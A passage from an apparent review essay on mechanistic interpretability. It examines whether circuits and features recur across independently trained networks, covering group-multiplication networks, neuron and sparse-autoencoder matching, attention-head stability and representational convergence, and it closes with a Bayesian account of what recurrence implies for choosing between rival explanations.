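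For the standard representation, the 84.8% fit can't distinguish a network that multiplies matrices and takes traces from one that counts the cards *ab* and *c* send to the same place. The trace of a 5×5 shuffling matrix is the number of cards that stay where they are, and removing the unchanging direction subtracts 1. The trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹) is therefore the number of cards that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus 1. The two networks' scores differ only by that constant, so they rank every answer in the same way with the same gaps.

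Stander and colleagues also give evidence that they think favours the coset account. The matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect neurons to be constant within cosets. Neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, while the correlation between neurons tied to related subgroups was about zero. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what previously took a pair. This should help under the coset account, and the loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

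The choice of account also affects how different the networks seem. Some neurons follow the cosets of a 10-element subgroup, and they concentrate on one of S5's two 5-dimensional representations in some runs and on the second in others. Chughtai and colleagues would count these as two circuits, while Stander and colleagues say they behave identically and should count as one. Part of the variation between seeds may therefore come from the method of classification. This makes the S5 counts harder to interpret, but I don't expect it to save strong universality, because it offers no obvious way to merge the different rotation speeds in the cyclic groups.

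### Five points that the matrices shuffle

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tried to reconcile the two accounts. They trained 100 networks on S5 and found that both earlier teams had described single neurons correctly but, in their view, had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step unexplained. Stander and colleagues had not said why a neuron uses its particular numbers when many others would also give zero for a match.

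The matrices of a representation can permute a set of points. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Multiplying any of them by ρ(*g*) gives another of the five, so each matrix acts on the points just as *g* acts on the cards. The same neuron can therefore look like part of a matrix calculation to one team and like a coset detector to another.

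In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, there is a neuron for every pair of points *p* and *q*, and all the neurons share one fixed direction *v*. Up to scaling, the score for an answer *c* is

score(*c*) = −Σ (*p* · ρ(*c*)*q*) × ReLU[*p* · ρ(*a*)*v* − *v* · ρ(*b*)*q*],

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The dot products with *v* inside the ReLU measure how far along this direction a point lies. Measured this way, the five points could have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron would then be the card-checking neuron from before. If *ab* moves *q* to *p*, the two measurements cancel and the neuron is silent. If the neuron fires, it counts against every answer that moves *q* to *p*.

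As long as the five values are different, every wrong answer in this circuit gets a penalty and the right answer gets none. With the values above, a wrong answer that swaps just two middle places gets a penalty equal to the difference between their values, which ranges from 2 to 8. Changing *a* and *b* only relabels the points, so the right answer leads by at least 2 for all 14,400 pairs.

The formula also narrows the disagreement about matrix multiplication. Rearranging it shows that the hidden layer passes on ρ(*a*)*M*ρ(*b*), where *M* is a fixed matrix that depends on *v* and the points. In a sense, the network does multiply the matrices for *a* and *b*, but it puts *M* between them, which the original algorithm does not, and its neurons do this by comparing positions.

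Wu and colleagues use their account to explain why networks tend to learn some representations over others. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, so representations with more points require more neurons.

| Representation of S5 | Dimension | How often networks learned it | Fewest points | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | Most often | 2 | 2 (a special case) |
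| Standard | 4 | Most often | 5 | 25 |
| One 5-dimensional | 5 | Less often | 6 | 36 |
| Standard with sign | 4 | Less often | 10 | 100 |
| Other 5-dimensional | 5 | Less often | 12 | 144 |
| 6-dimensional | 6 | Never | 20 | 400 |

This solves the puzzle of the two 4-dimensional representations, since one needs 25 neurons and the other 100. It would also explain why no network learned the 6-dimensional representation with only 128 neurons available. But one of the 5-dimensional representations needs 144 neurons, also more than 128, and some networks learned both of them, so the number of neurons can't be a strict limit. The explanation also came after the tallies it explains.

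### Testing an explanation by proving that the network is accurate

Wu and colleagues argue that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without trying every input. To test an explanation, they use a program that builds an idealised network following it exactly. For each input pair, the program computes the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others in the idealised network. It also computes an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must give the correct answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs for which this holds.

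If the explanation is false, the guarantee is still true but covers few pairs or none, because the idealised network is too far from the real one. The program must also run faster than checking every pair, since otherwise the explanation would contribute nothing. For the five-point account, it took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

All 100 networks were almost perfectly accurate. The five-point account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The guarantee was near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, with an average of 50.4%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 lacked the structure their account requires. In some, the direction *v* varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%.

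A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. This is weaker evidence against cosets than it seems, because Stander and colleagues did not specify everything that a proof needs. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about the missing details, and they concede that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A high guarantee is more informative than a low one because it shows that the explanation closely matches the weights, though a different explanation might match them just as well.

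Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used as evidence that networks use cosets, but on networks that add numbers modulo 53, and got much the same results. These networks cannot be using cosets in the way that Stander and colleagues describe, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
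|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the input weights for *a* and *b* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in the addition networks too. Wu and colleagues explain this by splitting ReLU(*x*) into *x*/2 and |*x*|/2. In their circuit the *x*/2 parts cancel across neurons, so the switch roughly doubles the logits, which raises the probability of the correct answer in a network that already gets it right. The result that had seemed to favour cosets therefore also fits other algorithms.

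All of these interventions alter a whole layer. An interchange intervention on a single neuron would test a more specific prediction and might better distinguish between the accounts.

### What recurred in these networks

Across the three studies, researchers trained several hundred networks and repeatedly found weights concentrated on a few representations and neurons that were nearly constant within cosets. This recurrence makes it very likely that the pattern is real, but it does not establish Chughtai and colleagues' explanation, because the coset account also fits the concentration on representations. Another thousand networks with the same pattern would not help researchers choose between the explanations.

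Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. All 100 had both the concentration on representations and the neurons tied to cosets, but by inspection only 55 had the complete five-point structure. Anyone who took the first two features as proof of the mechanism would have wrongly concluded that every network had it. The gap is wider for A5, where 78% of the networks did not fit the account.

The other 45 networks may work in a partly similar way. Wu and colleagues found that those with a varying direction *v* had higher loss and larger weights than the rest, and suggest that training had left them stuck at a poor solution. In these networks, the directions still lay in a single plane. Whether they have a damaged version of the same mechanism or a different one depends on how closely two mechanisms have to match to count as the same.

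Each of the three accounts describes a family of related circuits and finds that different networks use different members of it, so each is compatible with weak universality and gives little support to the strong form. Chughtai and colleagues may well have been right that the networks share a family of circuits, even though they seem to have been wrong, or at least incomplete, about how those circuits work.

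## What recurs across seeds and sizes in larger networks

Unlike for group multiplication, researchers have no list of possible circuits for networks trained on photographs or ordinary text. Most studies of these larger networks therefore compare parts, such as neurons or attention heads, and each study uses its own rule for deciding when two parts match. The results range from barely 1% of neurons recurring to near-perfect matches for a whole layer of attention heads, partly because the matching rules differ.

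### Neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four almost equally accurate image classifiers, based on AlexNet, from different seeds. For every neuron in one network, they searched the same layer of another for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly across a large set of images. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations always rise and fall together in proportion. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no match above 0.5. That share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

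Some of the neurons without a match may do part of a job that the other network divides up differently. Li and colleagues imagine one network covering human faces with six neurons and another with five, so one of the six has no partner. To test for this, they predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, these sums used 2.5 neurons on average and had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 for sums that could use the whole layer without a penalty. So small groups of neurons can correspond across networks even where single neurons don't. The method showed little beyond the second layer because predictions for later layers were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

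Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models, using five GPT-2 seeds and 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words). They searched every neuron in each of the other networks, so some good matches would turn up by luck. To correct for this, they repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted the best correlation they found there. Their definition of a universal neuron uses this corrected score. Just over 1% of neurons met the definition in GPT2-medium and in Pythia-160M, and 4.16% did in GPT2-small. They consider whether larger models have fewer universal neurons, but size alone can't explain the gap, since Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT2-small and has the lower share.

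Their definition averages over four other networks, which could hide the fact that a neuron has a perfect match in two of them and none in the rest. This seems to be rare. For the universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average, so a neuron with a counterpart in one network usually had one in all four.

Many universal neurons have simple functions. Some fire on a single word, some fire when the previous token contained a comma, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that fires on the letter and on tokens that begin with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training. Ablating them significantly increased the model's loss, so the models rely on them.

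The other 99% of a network need not be unique to its seed, since networks can represent the same features with different combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. They also found a coarser pattern in all five seeds of GPT2-medium. From about halfway through the network, more and more neurons raise the probability of a particular set of tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set take over. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters mostly show the same pattern.

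### Dictionary features and an unstable tool

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features that are spread over many neurons. If the features found in two networks don't match, the networks may differ, or the autoencoders may have described similar networks in different ways. To isolate the second possibility, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on one fixed network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed.

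An autoencoder has two directions for each feature. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes when the autoencoder reconstructs the network's activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

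Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of them. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight.

The choice of 0.7 as the threshold does not explain this result, because most features had either a close partner or a poor one, with fewer in between. Some of the unshared features were also meaningful. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other was a feature for characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses. Barez and colleagues list this instability across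 seeds as a known failure mode of the method.

The overlap also depends on the autoencoders' settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the autoencoders more features and rose when they trained them longer. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common, but they used smaller autoencoders of a different design.

Each of these comparisons used only one network, so the figures don't measure a difference between networks, but they matter for anyone who uses autoencoders to look for one. Suppose someone trains one autoencoder on each of two Pythia seeds and finds that 40% of the features match. Two autoencoders trained on the same seed match only slightly better, so the 40% figure is weak evidence that the seeds learned different features. The comparison needs a control, such as a second autoencoder for each network, to show how much of the disagreement comes from the autoencoders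 alone.

Autoencoders can also create false agreement. Another team had reported good matches between features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned that the autoencoders used had all started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depend on that shared seed.

Some of the disagreement may be superficial, because the unmatched directions tend to lie in subspaces that do recur. For example, two networks might both represent faces, one with five neurons and the other with six.

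### Attention heads

This difficulty doesn't arise with attention heads, because researchers can see what a head attends to without training a second network. On a given prompt, a head's attention pattern is a grid of numbers showing how much the head draws on each earlier position when it processes each token. Positions in the text are the same for every network, so researchers can compare the grids directly.

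Bali and colleagues, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 configurations of GPT-like models with between two and twelve layers. They trained 24 of them 50 times each and the two largest, both versions of GPT-2 small, five times each, for a total of 1,210 networks. They compared two heads by the cosine similarity of their grids, averaged over 100 prompts, and matched each head in a reference network with the most similar head in the same layer of every other network. A head's stability is its average similarity to these matches.

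In a network with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep configurations had a similar dip around the middle. Allowing heads to match with heads in other layers raised the scores slightly, but the dip remained. The score is an average over heads, not the fraction of heads that recur, so 0.70 could mean that every head has a mediocre match or that half of them score 1.0 and the other half 0.4.

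Part of any score is guaranteed, because a head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so every head gives all its attention to the first token when it processes that token. If one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the current one, their grids have a cosine similarity of 0.5 on a prompt of two tokens, even though the heads do quite different things. On a prompt of *n* tokens the similarity is 1/*n*, or 0.02 for 50 tokens. This may partly explain why stability fell sharply when the researchers lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, though they attribute the fall to the greater variety of interactions in longer text. The effect on their main results is probably small, since they asked for prompts of 15 to 80 tokens.

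A bigger problem is that heads in the same layer can resemble each other. When Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its layer, the heads in early and late layers were the most alike and those in the middle the most distinctive. Stability followed the same pattern, high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, almost any of them will match any other well, so a high score does not show that a particular head recurs. Gurnee and colleagues describe a possible cause. Heads often put all their attention on the first token, which seems to switch them off, and two heads that are switched off look identical even if they behave differently when active.

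The stability score does not subtract a baseline for this. One could compare a head's best match in another network with its best match among its own neighbours, and count the head as recurring only if the match in the other network is clearly closer. Without such a correction, the high scores in early and late layers are hard to interpret. The low scores in the middle layers are more informative, because a distinctive head should be easy to recognise if it turns up in another network, and many of these heads had no close match.

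Bali and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, from Adam to AdamW. AdamW adds a small pull towards zero on the weights at every step. This clearly improved stability in the eight- and twelve-layer networks and in all the networks made only of attention heads, but only slightly in shallow networks that also had layers of neurons. The networks' ability to predict text barely changed.

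The researchers had tried AdamW because layers tended to be less stable when their heads had larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to. In the eight-layer example, the correlation between query weight size and stability across layers was −0.84. This is weak evidence by itself because it rests on eight points, and the perfect correlations they report for two-layer networks are uninformative because two points always lie on a line. Changing the optimiser was a better test, and it showed that how often a head recurs can depend on a training choice that hardly affects performance.

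Unstable heads can still be important. In later layers, ablating a less stable head tended to damage the network's predictions more, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was the part of these networks that varied least. Bali and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks with different heads behave so similarly. But they measured the residual stream and the heads in different ways, so the two results are not directly comparable. For the residual stream they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which roughly measures whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other, and ignores any rotation of the activations.

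### Circuits across sizes and model families

A circuit can recur even when its heads do not. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models of different sizes throughout training, focusing mainly on the Mary-and-John task. Earlier work on GPT-2 had described an algorithm for this task. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, a second group uses this to steer later heads away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name, "Mary".

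For each step, the researchers ablated the connections from the heads that the algorithm predicts, then divided the effect by that of ablating everything that could have influenced the same point in the network. If the predicted heads accounted for the whole effect, the ratio would be 100%. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly promote "Mary" or suppress "John". This held for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the ratio stayed fairly constant during training once the circuit had formed.

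Meanwhile, the heads that carried out the steps kept changing. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task. Comparing heads by location would therefore suggest that the circuit had changed, even though its steps stayed the same. If the same job can move between heads within one training run, it is not surprising that different networks do it in different places.

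Tigges and colleagues tested for an algorithm they already had in mind, and with a ratio of 50%, other processes may also contribute. The circuits also differed in some details. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, which respond to a repeated name directly, while the larger models did. Heads that suppress repeated names made the right answer less likely in GPT-2 and more likely in Pythia. Whether all these models use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

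Heads that copy names also appeared at similar times, after 2 to 8 billion tokens, in models of every size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at about the same point in training in every seed of Pythia-14M.

All of this evidence comes from one family of models, trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the result might not extend to other families or harder tasks. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* somewhat supports that warning. It compares models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on the simple task of deciding which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads supplied the relevant information. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

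Different model families usually differ in data, architecture and training procedure at once, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Five Qwen models with the same circuit are weaker evidence of universality than five unrelated models would be, because whatever led one Qwen model to the circuit probably affected the others.

Vision models from different sources may have more in common. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder that can follow features through several layers. They trained one copy on two large vision models together, which gave them a single list of features for both. For a class such as "rabbit", they found each model's circuit in terms of these features and kept only the features that both circuits used. These shared features, typically a few hundred, achieved 89% to 98% of the full circuits'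 accuracy in both models.

Training one tool on both models avoids matching two separately trained lists of features, where Paulo and Belrose found much disagreement. But the result shows only that the shared part is nearly sufficient. Chen and colleagues' two subgraphs of GPT-2 showed that one sufficient circuit does not rule out another, and the models might not share the other one. Two models can also have a feature in common but rely on it to different degrees, as hundreds more features were available in both vision models but used by only one model's circuit for the class.

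### Whole representations

The boldest claims of convergence are about entire layers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that models represent the world more similarly as they improve, even when one learned from images and another from text. Their evidence includes similarity scores between vision models shown photographs and language models given the matching captions. They accept that two models can't fully converge if one has information the other lacks, and they found that more detailed captions brought the representations closer together.

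Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of this convergence is an artefact of measurement. One problem is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. When a study uses few inputs and wide representations, CKA and similar scores are well above zero even for unrelated networks. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of inputs. Larger models tend to be wider, so they can appear to converge even when their representations have not become more alike.

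The other problem is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, which gives luck many more opportunities. For *M* pairs, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

μ + *C*σ√(log *M*),

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and *C* is a constant. Going from 144 pairs to 2,304 increases the second term by about 25%.

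To correct for both problems, they repeatedly shuffle the inputs, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recalculate the score each time. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. If a study reports the best of all layer pairs, they also take the best pair after each shuffle. The corrected score is zero unless the original score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

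After this correction, most of the convergence in global scores such as CKA disappeared, but a local score remained significant. This score compares the *k* nearest neighbours of each photograph in the vision model with those of its caption in the language model, and measures the fraction that match. For unrelated models, the expected fraction is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs and does not depend on the models' width. The models matched in which inputs were close together, but not in how close they were.

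Gröger and colleagues' criticism also applies to some comparisons of parts. Gurnee and colleagues largely corrected for luck, because their baseline took the best of many neurons, just as their score did. The stability score for attention heads also takes the best match, but it has no such baseline. The residual-stream result has the problem with width, because Bali and colleagues used CKA on only 100 prompts and many of their networks had 512-dimensional residual streams. If each prompt counted as one input, the chance score could have been high. Retrained copies of a network are probably more alike than chance would make them, but we can't tell how much more from the uncorrected score.

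Other critics doubt that even shared neighbourhoods show that models represent the world in the same way. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) concludes that the representations of vision and language models match in coarse structure but not in overall organisation. For example, both might place dogs near other dogs and far from bridges, but arrange the breeds quite differently. This may be compatible with Gröger and colleagues' result. In a sample of 1,000 varied photographs, the nearest neighbours of a dog may just be the other dogs, so two models can share neighbours without matching in fine detail.

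The trend toward closer alignment in better models is also in doubt. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that some of the evidence depends heavily on how researchers run the evaluation. Among earlier language models, those that performed better aligned more closely with vision models, but this relationship does not hold for newer families.

### Where the methods agree

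Across these methods, coarse features recur more often than fine ones. Few individual neurons have counterparts in other seeds, but small groups of neurons and the overall arrangement of roles recur more widely. The steps for the Mary-and-John task persisted while the heads carrying them out changed. The networks trained on group multiplication likewise shared a family of circuits but used different members of it.

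Comparing groups of neurons can't find less agreement than comparing single neurons, so some of this pattern is true by definition. If every neuron in one network had an exact counterpart in another, every group would have one too, while groups can match without any single neuron matching. The experiments show how large the gap is, but its size is hard to compare between studies because 1% of neurons, a head similarity of 0.70 and 89% of a circuit's accuracy have no common scale.

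Two other patterns are less certain. In both the image classifiers and the language models' attention heads, the parts closest to the input matched best, although similarity between neighbouring heads may exaggerate this. Networks with more similar training also tend to have more similar mechanisms. Results from the Qwen models support this, but very few studies have compared circuits across model families, and results from the vision models suggest that quite different networks can sometimes share most of a circuit.

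None of these studies reports the base rate of a particular mechanism in a large set of networks. Researchers could measure one using Bali and colleagues' 50 retrainings of one configuration. They could choose a head with a known function in one network and count how many of the other 49 have a head that does the same thing, using interchange interventions to check the matches.

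## How recurrence is supposed to favour one explanation

Knowing how many networks use a mechanism would help someone choose between two incompatible explanations of one network. The recurrence argument is that the explanation whose mechanism also appears in independently trained networks is better supported. Choosing between explanations is probably the most demanding of the several purposes for which researchers appeal to recurrence.

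### What researchers use recurrence to show

Olah and colleagues did not rely on recurrence to support their explanations of single neurons. Their seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves all concern that one network. For example, when they generated images to make one of these neurons fire strongly, the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs that activated one detector, it gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

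Olah and colleagues used universality mainly to decide what kind of research makes sense, and they treated recurrence as evidence for universality itself. They would consider it extremely strong evidence that features are universal if neuroscientists found a feature in a brain that had first been discovered in an artificial network.

Chughtai and colleagues recommend "robustness checks" in many models, but their aim is to find all the mechanisms that could produce a behaviour. This can make it harder to choose between explanations. If networks trained from a hundred new seeds reveal three mechanisms that nobody had thought of, the original network has three more candidate explanations.

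Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, come closer to the recurrence argument. They trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each. One feature in the first transformer responded to Arabic script, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of its best match in the second. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, versus 0.46 for neurons.

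Bricken and colleagues write that universality could be "significant evidence that the features we're extracting are 'real', or at least reproducible". They use recurrence to argue against one rival explanation, that the features are just artefacts of the autoencoder. They add that if the recurring features are artefacts, the autoencoder at least produces them consistently. This qualification matters because a method with a consistent quirk would produce the same artefact twice.

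*Position* (2026), a paper on why researchers should study training, makes the broader claim that researchers can be confident a structure is linked to a behaviour once they have confirmed the link throughout training and across different settings. It cites a study that trained hundreds of small models and correlated their attention patterns with how they handled unfamiliar kinds of input. Differences between models are useful in a study like this because, if every model had the same attention pattern and the same behaviour, the two might be unrelated. A link is much more likely if the behaviour changes whenever the pattern does.

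### The argument step by step

Call the network we want to explain A, and the two candidate mechanisms M1 and M2. The argument then has five premises.

1. Two incompatible explanations fit A. On one, A uses M1, and on the other, it uses M2.
2. Researchers find M1 in other networks. They look equally hard for M2 and do not find it.
3. What they find in the other networks is the same mechanism that the first explanation attributes to A.
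4. The training runs are independent enough for several matches to count for more than one.
5. What is common among networks trained like A is probably true of A.

The conclusion is that A probably uses M1.

Méloux and colleagues' results on non-identifiability show that one network can have rival explanations, which is where the argument starts. But a team that has proposed M1 may never search the other networks for its rival, M2. If so, M2's absence from the team's results is not evidence against it. The standard of sameness determines whether a mechanism in another network counts as the same one, and how much evidence each match provides.

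### How much a match is worth

Suppose for now that all networks trained like A use the same mechanism, and that M1 and M2 start out equally likely. Researchers test five more networks for M1. If the networks use M1, each test reports a match with probability *h*. This may be well below 1, because a test can miss a mechanism that takes a slightly different form. If the networks use M2, each test reports a match with probability *f*, because M2 may look enough like M1 to pass. Assuming that the tests err independently, the odds in favour of M1 after *k* matches in *n* networks are

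(*h*/*f*)ᵏ × ((1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ to 1.

The table applies this formula to three standards of sameness. The values of *h* and *f* are made up for illustration.

| Standard | *h* | *f* | Effect of a match on the odds | Effect of a non-match | Matches in five networks | Final odds on M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.1 | × 7 | × 0.33 | 4 | About 800 to 1 |
| Loose | 0.98 | 0.9 | × 1.09 | × 0.2 | 5 | About 1.5 to 1 |
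| Strict | 0.05 | 0.001 | × 50 | × 0.95 | 0 | About 0.78 to 1 |

Each row shows the most likely number of matches if the networks really do use M1. With the medium standard, that result is close to conclusive. With the loose standard, all five networks match, but they probably would have matched even if they didn't use M1. With the strict standard, the most likely result is no matches, which counts slightly against the correct explanation. One match in five would be strong evidence for M1, giving odds of about 41 to 1, but five networks that use M1 have only a 23% chance of producing any matches.

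The number of matches therefore means little without *h* and *f*. In this example, the result that all five seeds have the circuit is about 500 times weaker evidence than the result that four of the five do.

Researchers could estimate *h* by running the test on networks known to use M1, and *f* by running it on networks known to use M2. They might write such networks by hand or train them to follow a known rule. Makou and colleagues did something similar when they checked that their method could distinguish two transformers' rules. Most of the studies of larger networks described earlier report matches without estimating either number.

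### When the test passes both explanations

If *h* equals *f*, the odds stay even however many networks match. This is probably the usual case, because M1 and M2 became rivals by passing the same tests in A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that two incompatible explanations can both have high interchange intervention accuracy. Both may then pass in every other network too, as with the four XOR formulas. In the dispute over group multiplication, for example, interventions that had seemed to favour cosets gave the same results in networks that could not be using cosets.

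If a test can distinguish M1 from M2, it is usually better to apply it to A before turning to other networks. With the medium standard, a match in A would give odds of 7 to 1 without training new networks. Other networks can still provide useful evidence in two situations.

Recurrence can favour a true explanation over false ones that fit the first network by luck. If researchers test 1,000 false explanations on that network, and each has a 1% chance of passing, about ten will pass. If they then test those ten, unchanged, on a second network, on average 0.1 of them will pass again, while a true explanation of a shared mechanism will usually pass both times. For this to work, they have to choose the ten before looking at the second network. If they search all 1,000 again, they will find about ten more lucky fits, some of which may resemble the first ten.

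The other is when M1 and M2 make the same predictions in A but different ones elsewhere. For example, formulas that agree on every case of XOR might make different predictions about networks trained on a related task with more inputs. The researchers would in effect be running a new experiment, but what they learn about A would depend on A working the same way as networks trained on a different task.

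Recurrence does not eliminate rival explanations that keep fitting for a systematic reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a related point about simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between explanations that fit equally well. In one example, two minimal explanations are mirror images under a symmetry of the model, so no preference that treats mirror images alike can choose between them. Recurrence cannot choose between them either if exchanging two neurons turns one explanation into the other, because random starting weights should lead to each about equally often, giving both a base rate of one half.

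### From most networks to this one

The odds of 800 to 1 depended on the assumption that all the networks use the same mechanism. This is a strong assumption, because the networks trained on group multiplication did not all learn the same representations.

Suppose instead that researchers have a perfect test, and find M1 in 35 of 50 seeds and M2 in the other 15. A comes from the same training procedure, and both explanations fit it equally well. If every base rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the probability that A uses M1 is

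(35 + 1)/(50 + 2) ≈ 0.69.

This formula is called the rule of succession. Training more networks would not raise the probability much. If M1 appeared in 3,500 of 5,000 seeds, the probability would be 0.70. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the base rate, but A could still be one of the 30% that use M2.

We can recalculate the medium example without assuming that the networks are all alike. The researchers still get four matches in five, with *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, but now any base rate is possible. The probability that A uses M1 falls from 99.9% to about 77%, or odds of about 3.3 to 1. Nearly all the strength of the original result came from assuming that whatever is true of the other networks is true of A.

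Finding M1 in only 35 of 50 seeds rules out strong universality, which would have justified that assumption. Under strong universality, the base rate of M1 would be either 0 or 1, so good evidence about the other networks would be equally good evidence about A.

Weak universality supports the weaker conclusion that A uses some member of the family. This favours M1 over M2 if M1 belongs to the family and M2 doesn't. If both belong to it, finding a member of the family in every seed gives no reason to prefer either.

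A single fairly informative experiment on A can outweigh the base rate from other networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a Bayesian approach in which researchers give each explanation a prior probability, possibly drawing on related studies, and then update it using data from the network. In the example above, 35 of 50 seeds give prior odds of 36 to 16, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of M1. If a new intervention on A then produces a result five times as likely under M2 as under M1, the odds on M1 fall to 0.45 to 1, and M2 becomes the more probable explanation, at 69%.

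The base rate also depends on which networks count as "trained like A". Wu and colleagues found that some networks that lacked their proposed structure had higher loss than the rest. If A has low loss, a researcher should probably use the base rate among low-loss networks. But each extra condition leaves fewer networks to count, and a precise enough description of A would leave only A.

### Shared data and shared methods

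Networks trained from fifty different seeds normally share their data, architecture and training procedure, so they may not provide fifty independent pieces of evidence. Philosophers of science discuss a similar problem under the name robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several models of a population make different simplifying assumptions but lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. William Wimsatt extended the idea to other ways of detecting something, such as different instruments, and warned that methods can seem independent while sharing a source of error. In a 1993 critique of Levins, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober questioned how agreement among models could be evidence of truth when all the models might be false.

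On Jonah Schupbach's more recent account, new evidence is different enough if it could rule out some explanation of the agreement found so far. For example, suppose two thermometers from the same factory both read 31 degrees. A third from that factory could not rule out a design fault, but one from another manufacturer could.

Several things could explain why M1 seems to appear in fifty seeds. An unusual set of starting weights could have produced M1 in one network, but is unlikely to have done so in all fifty. The shared data and architecture may also have led every network to M1. That would weaken the case for expecting M1 in networks with different data or a different architecture. It would not weaken the case for using M1 to explain A, because A had the same data and architecture, so whatever led the others to M1 would have influenced A in the same way.

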